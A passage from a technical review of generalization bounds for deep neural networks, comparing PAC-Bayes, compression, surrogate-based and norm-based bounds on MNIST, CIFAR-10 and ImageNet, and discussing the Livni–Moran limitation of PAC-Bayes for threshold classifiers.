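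Experiments by Bazinet and colleagues show how much a network can learn in the first stage. On CIFAR-10, they trained the prior network on 60% or 70% of the available images. The second stage then moved the weights so little that the divergence was only 1.6, compared with about 9.9 for the term ln(2√n/δ) with 10,000 examples and 99% confidence. The resulting bound was 14.0%, and the test error was 11.3%. On MNIST, with a prior trained on 20% of the images, the divergence was 4.7 and the bound was 2.3%.

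The same happened with compression. After pretraining on half of the CIFAR-10 images, the best bound came from an update that took only about 30 bytes to describe and improved the network little, if at all. In both cases, the remaining images mostly served to test an already trained network. These bounds are valid and close to the true error, but they explain little about why the first stage succeeded.

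*From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) instead learns the prior from the same examples that the bound uses. The training method adds noise so that no single example has much influence on the result, a property called differential privacy. This limits how much the prior can depend on the training set, and the bound includes a correction for the remaining dependence. The method gave non-vacuous bounds on MNIST for overparameterized networks.

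### Bounds on the deployed network

Users usually want a guarantee for the network they will actually use, with its weights unchanged. Three recent methods aim to provide one.

Than and Phan divide the space of images into 200 regions and count the training images in each. Their bound is the training error plus a term calculated from these counts. They applied it to 30 unmodified ImageNet networks with up to 645 million weights. When they used ImageNet's validation images to choose the regions, the lowest bound was 30.0%, for a network with a test error of 20.3%. With randomly chosen regions, the lowest was 40.1%.

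These figures rest on a theorem that cannot be correct as stated. With random regions, the bound for each of the 30 networks is its training error plus 36.65 percentage points. The added term depends on neither the labels nor the network, so the random-label argument applies. In the 2016 experiments, an Inception network fitted 95.2% of random ImageNet labels, so the formula would give it a bound of about 41%, but its test error was 99.9%. The theorem covers this case because it allows the network to depend on the training set in any way. The proof goes wrong by conditioning on the learned network while still treating the training examples as independent draws. That is valid for a network chosen without the training set, but then Hoeffding's inequality would add only about 0.12 points.

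Than and Phan also report that test error and a quantity they call alignment have a correlation of 0.986 across six networks. They calculated alignment from each network's errors on the validation images, so it is close to a weighted test error, and the high correlation is unsurprising.

The alternative bound in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* follows a similar pattern. It lies between 8.8% and 10.3% for five networks of very different sizes, and it always equals the training error plus 8.70 percentage points. Adding a fixed amount to the training error can give a valid bound only under conditions that prevent the networks from memorizing random labels.

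Bazinet and colleagues use a second network, called a *surrogate*, that is easier to bound. Whenever the deployed network is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two networks disagree, so

error of deployed network ≤ error of surrogate + probability that the two disagree.

A PAC-Bayes or compression bound limits the surrogate's error. Estimating how often the surrogate and the deployed network disagree requires only unlabelled images that neither network trained on. When the surrogates were pretrained on part of the training set, the best bounds on the deployed networks' error were 3.45% on MNIST and 28.1% on CIFAR-10, while their test errors were 0.5% and 5.8%.

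Much of the looseness on CIFAR-10 comes from counting some of the surrogate's mistakes twice. The compressed surrogate had a test error of 15.0%, about 9 points higher than the deployed network's. So the surrogate was wrong and the deployed network right on at least about 9% of test images. Each of these images counts once as a surrogate error and again as a disagreement between the networks, because without labels we can't tell which network was right. The final bound with this surrogate was 35.1%.

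The lowest bounds that Bazinet and colleagues report are 1.8% on MNIST and 17.4% on CIFAR-10. For these, the surrogate trained on a random subset of the labelled examples, and the rest served as an ordinary test set. They also tried surrogates determined by a deliberately chosen subset. The remaining examples still serve as a test set, but the bound has to allow for the number of possible subsets. For 100 examples chosen from 30,000, this allowance makes the margin about 11 percentage points at 95% confidence. The best bound of this kind on CIFAR-10 was 57.1%.

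Göring and colleagues obtained a lower bound on CIFAR-10 by training five extra networks, each on four-fifths of the training set. For each extra network, they made three measurements:

1. They classified the omitted images by looking up the most similar training images, as measured by the activity in the network's last hidden layer, and counted the errors.
2. They counted how often this nearest-neighbour classifier disagreed with the extra network on the omitted images.
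3. They counted how often the extra network disagreed with the deployed network on unlabelled test images.

For a standard 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, the three measurements were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. Allowing for the limited number of images raised their total from 8.7% to 12.4%, compared with a test error of 4.3%. The best bounds were 2.6% on MNIST and 44.6% on CIFAR-100.

The guarantee holds without the nearest-neighbour step. The omitted images have labels, so one could count the extra network's errors on them directly, and that count can never exceed the first two measurements combined. The nearest-neighbour step is included to show where the errors come from. For instance, a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) had a vacuous bound on CIFAR-100, and all three measurements were high, at 43.7%, 20.2% and 35.4%.

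Göring and colleagues also tested whether this grouping of similar images matters for generalization. They trained networks on SVHN with a penalty for representing images of the same class similarly. The networks still fitted nearly all the training labels, but their test accuracy fell towards chance. This suggests that the grouping contributes to low test error, though such a strong penalty may have disrupted training in other ways.

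Their lowest bounds are for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which they built on features from DINOv2, a large network already trained on other images, without any further training. On held-out images, the bounds were 1.4% for CIFAR-10 and 23.1% for ImageNet, within about two points of the measured errors. The bounds hold only if the images used to compute them played no part in training DINOv2. They cover only the nearest-neighbour classifier and do not explain why the features are good.

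| Bound | Used besides the labelled training set | Classifier covered | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, 2017 | nothing | network with random weights | about 17% | – | – |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2021 | nothing | network with random weights | about 2.3% | – | – |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | nothing | compressed network | 11.6% | 58.2% | – |
| Bazinet and colleagues, pretrained surrogate | unlabelled images | deployed network | 3.45% | 28.1% | – |
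| Bazinet and colleagues, surrogate with a labelled test set | unlabelled images | deployed network | 1.8% | 17.4% | – |
| Göring and colleagues, trained from scratch | unlabelled images | deployed network | 2.6% | 12.4% | – |
| Göring and colleagues, DINOv2 features | pretrained features | nearest-neighbour classifier | – | 1.4% | 23.1% |

The table leaves out Than and Phan's figures because of the error in the proof. None of the remaining bounds covers a deployed network on ImageNet.

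### Bounds from weights and learned features

Other researchers have tried to bound the deployed network without a surrogate or extra networks. Norm bounds do this in principle, but Bazinet and colleagues found that a recent one gave a value of about 300 million percent for their MNIST network.

*Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, 2026) improves norm bounds for networks with one hidden layer by using a path norm that measures how far each hidden unit's weights moved during training, instead of how large they are. Suppose there are 10,000 hidden units and one output, each output weight is 0.01, and each hidden unit starts with a weight vector of length 1. The ordinary path norm is then 10,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 100. If training moves each weight vector by only 0.01, the new path norm is 10,000 × 0.01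 × 0.01 = 1. Lei and Xie report bounds below 1 for highly overparameterized networks and call them non-vacuous, but with ten equally frequent labels a bound must be below 0.9 to improve on guessing.

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the idea of giving each classifier a share of the failure probability. Instead of the share of a single classifier, they use the total share of all classifiers within a small distance of it. This is useful for networks, where a single setting of the weights has a prior probability of zero but its neighbourhood does not. For fully connected networks, their result has roughly the form

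test loss − training loss ≤ constant × √( (1/n) · Σ (input width + output width) · r ),

where the sum runs over the layers. The effective dimension r measures how many directions the features entering a layer really use. It is a smoothed count, so it can be less than 1.

This bound gives a useful percentage only if the effective dimension is very small. With 60,000 examples and three layers, each with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, an effective dimension of 5 gives 0.71 before multiplying by the constant. Reducing this to 0.1 would require an effective dimension of 0.1. Li and Xu report that most layers of a network trained on CIFAR-10 reach an effective dimension close to zero, and that their complexity measure falls as networks get larger.

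The bound covers the trained network itself, but its main version depends on the unknown distribution as well as the training set. A second version uses only the training set, but requires the features to vary in much the same directions on training images as on new ones. Li and Xu do not establish when this condition holds. The bound also contains an unspecified constant, so it does not yet give a numerical guarantee for MNIST or CIFAR-10.

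### What a small bound assumes

The description-length bound supports both sides of the earlier dispute over unstated assumptions. It is valid without any assumption about the labels, as Wilson argues. But it can be tight only in some cases, as Gastpar and colleagues argue, and these are the cases where the learned classifier has a short description in a code chosen beforehand.

One can prepare 1,000 different codes, in case any single one is a poor choice, and add ten bits to each description to record which code it uses. With 30,000 examples, this raises the bound by only about 0.02 percentage points. But it doesn't help with typical labellings, because only a tiny fraction of labellings have a short description in any of the 1,000 codes.

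A compression bound for MNIST shows something specific about the task, that a network with a short description can classify the digits well. It does not explain why training finds such a network. The 2018 ImageNet paper calls it an open question why networks are compressible, and Göring and colleagues likewise leave open how stochastic gradient descent comes to group images of the same class.

### An easy problem for which PAC-Bayes fails

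PAC-Bayes bounds can also be loose on problems that classical theory handles well. *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) gives an example with threshold rules on the whole numbers, each of which assigns one label to all numbers up to some k and the other label to all larger numbers.

This class of thresholds has a VC dimension of 1 and is easy to learn. Any threshold that fits the training data misclassifies only the numbers between it and the true threshold. Its error can exceed 25% only if no training example falls within the 25% of probability nearest the true threshold on one side. With 20 examples, the chance of this is at most 2 × 0.75^20, or about 0.6%, for any distribution.

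Livni and Moran nevertheless prove that no PAC-Bayes bound of the standard form can establish this for all distributions. For any learner, any sample size and any number N, there is a realizable distribution on which, with probability at least 1/16, either the divergence exceeds N or the learner's error exceeds 25%. This holds for every prior, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

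The hard distribution has to depend on the learner. Suppose a learner places its threshold at a training example. If the inputs are spread evenly over a huge range of numbers, the threshold can end up in a huge number of places, and no prior can give a high probability to all of them. A learner that chooses from 20 thresholds fixed in advance avoids this problem, because a uniform prior over them gives a divergence of at most ln(20), or about 3. But it can't separate inputs that all lie between two neighbouring thresholds. Livni and Moran find the hard distribution for each learner using Ramsey theory, a branch of mathematics that guarantees regular patterns in any sufficiently large structure.

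The range of numbers has to be extraordinarily large for this to matter, because the theorem's lower limit on the divergence depends on the size of the range only through a repeated logarithm, taken once for each training example. There are 2^6,272 possible greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness. Taking the natural logarithm of that number repeatedly gives about 4,350, 8.4, 2.1 and 0.75. Even for two training examples, the theorem gives no useful lower limit on the divergence for a range of this size. Livni and Moran call this weak dependence perhaps the biggest caveat of their result. They leave open whether PAC-Bayes could prove that thresholds are learnable from a sample whose size grows extremely slowly with the range.
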